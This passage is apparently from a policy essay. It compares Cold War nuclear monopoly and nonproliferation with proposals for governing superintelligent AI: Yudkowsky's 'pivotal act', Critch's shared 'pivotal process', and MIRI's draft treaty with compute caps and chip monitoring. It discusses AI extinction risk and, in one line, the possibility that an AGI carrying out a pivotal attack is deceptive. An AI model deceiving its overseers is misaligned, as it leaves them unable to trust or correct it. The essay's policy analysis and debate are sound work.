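Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why this didn't happen. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners struggled to find targets. They expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Europe. Officials felt little urgency, since one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

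So a country can have a monopoly and still not stop the next builder, because it overestimates its lead or can't strike hard enough. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was arguing about what the leader must do rather than predicting what it will do. An AGI capable of a pivotal act would also be much more powerful than 50 bombs.

Russell's mistake is more troubling for the argument. He too thought that disaster was certain unless the leader struck first. An attack would probably have killed millions, and the war it was meant to prevent still hasn't happened more than 75 years later, though luck may have had a lot to do with that. Russell was an exceptionally good logician, but his conclusion depended on his premise that a nuclear war was otherwise certain. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends just as heavily on his premise that unsafe AGI is otherwise certain to kill everyone.

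### One decisive act or many smaller ones

After its nuclear monopoly ended, the United States relied on a slower mix of security guarantees, treaties, export controls and sanctions. Each failed somewhere, but no single failure made the whole effort collapse, and several governments shared the work.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wants a similarly shared effort for AI. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe AGI if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. He argues that well before it had an AGI, the group could show influential outsiders what its systems could do, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

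Critch thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. A company that intended one would have to hire people willing to sabotage others, and those employees might not trust each other or the company's partners. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their safety and race to build AGI first. An AGI that carried out the attack might also be deceptive. Critch does think humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable dangerous computers in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't be the ones planning to do it.

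In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that would disable any computer that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world, and asked what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused. A commenter on Critch's first post objected that saying humanity should do something "is not a plan" if most institutions don't share the worry. Another reply to the sequel argued that extra partners and procedures might make the most careful developers' own project less likely to cause a disaster, but would slow them and so make a disaster from some other project more likely. Someone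 else defended small changes that add up, such as a process that gets a fifth of developers each year to take safety seriously.

Small changes did add up in the nuclear case, which supports Critch's argument. But the treaty came into force twenty-five years after Hiroshima, the main sanctions laws came later still, and these efforts never stopped a superpower from getting the bomb or brought the number of nuclear states close to zero. If AI developers are only months apart, a policy that works slowly would probably have to start with a measure that gains time.

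### Treaties modeled on nonproliferation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is meant to provide that time. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

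| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | NPT, 1968 | MIRI draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the technology | no state, in the end | five states | nobody |
| What it controls | raw materials and dangerous plants | nuclear material in states without the bomb | AI chips, large training runs, some research |
| Punishment | swift, with no veto | none in the treaty | sanctions, with attack as a last resort |

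According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft agreement's opening ban follows Article I of the NPT. The draft prohibits training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that about thirty models had exceeded at least tenfold by 2025. Members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, worth roughly $500,000, into monitored buildings. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would otherwise soon make the limits ineffective. A member would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT showed that the NPT has no such safeguard.

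The biggest difference from the NPT is that the two leading powers would also have to stop. That makes the draft more like the Baruch Plan, and it faces some of the same obstacles. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a deal could work without trust, but only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

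The United States and China have taken some steps toward talks. AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's White House visit in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump that month to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi, citing Reagan's arms agreement with Gorbachev. But that agreement limited weapons both countries already had, and each kept many others. Under a ban on superintelligence, neither side would have anything to fall back on if the other cheated.

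Enforcement by attack also has a worse record than its supporters suggest. The book's supplement cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but inspectors have been unable to account for its uranium since, and copies of an AI model would be much easier to hide.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes something closer to nuclear deterrence than to nonproliferation. Its plan delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up, while states keep the ability to destroy each other's computing power. The plan therefore allows many advanced developers but requires all of them to respect the delay.

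### What a failed alarm teaches

Kennedy's forecast didn't come true. If that's because people acted on it, its failure could be a reason to heed warnings about AI, even though it might seem a good reason to discount them.

The nuclear record mainly justifies discounting warnings that treat the ability to build a technology as a sign that someone will build it. Warnings based on what AI companies say they are trying to do are harder to dismiss.

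The alarm of the 1960s prompted some preventive measures, but these can explain only a small part of why fewer states built the bomb than predicted. Measures such as a treaty and firmer promises to Japan would have been reasonable even if the danger was exaggerated. Russell's alarm led him to call for a war, which would have been a catastrophe if he was wrong. By the same reasoning, even a doubtful warning about AI can justify tracking chips and developing ways to inspect data centers, but attacking another country's data centers would require much stronger evidence.

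Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that such evidence may come too late. Nuclear forecasters had decades to revise their estimates after each new test, but nobody will be left to revise forecasts about AI if the first unsafe superintelligence kills everyone.
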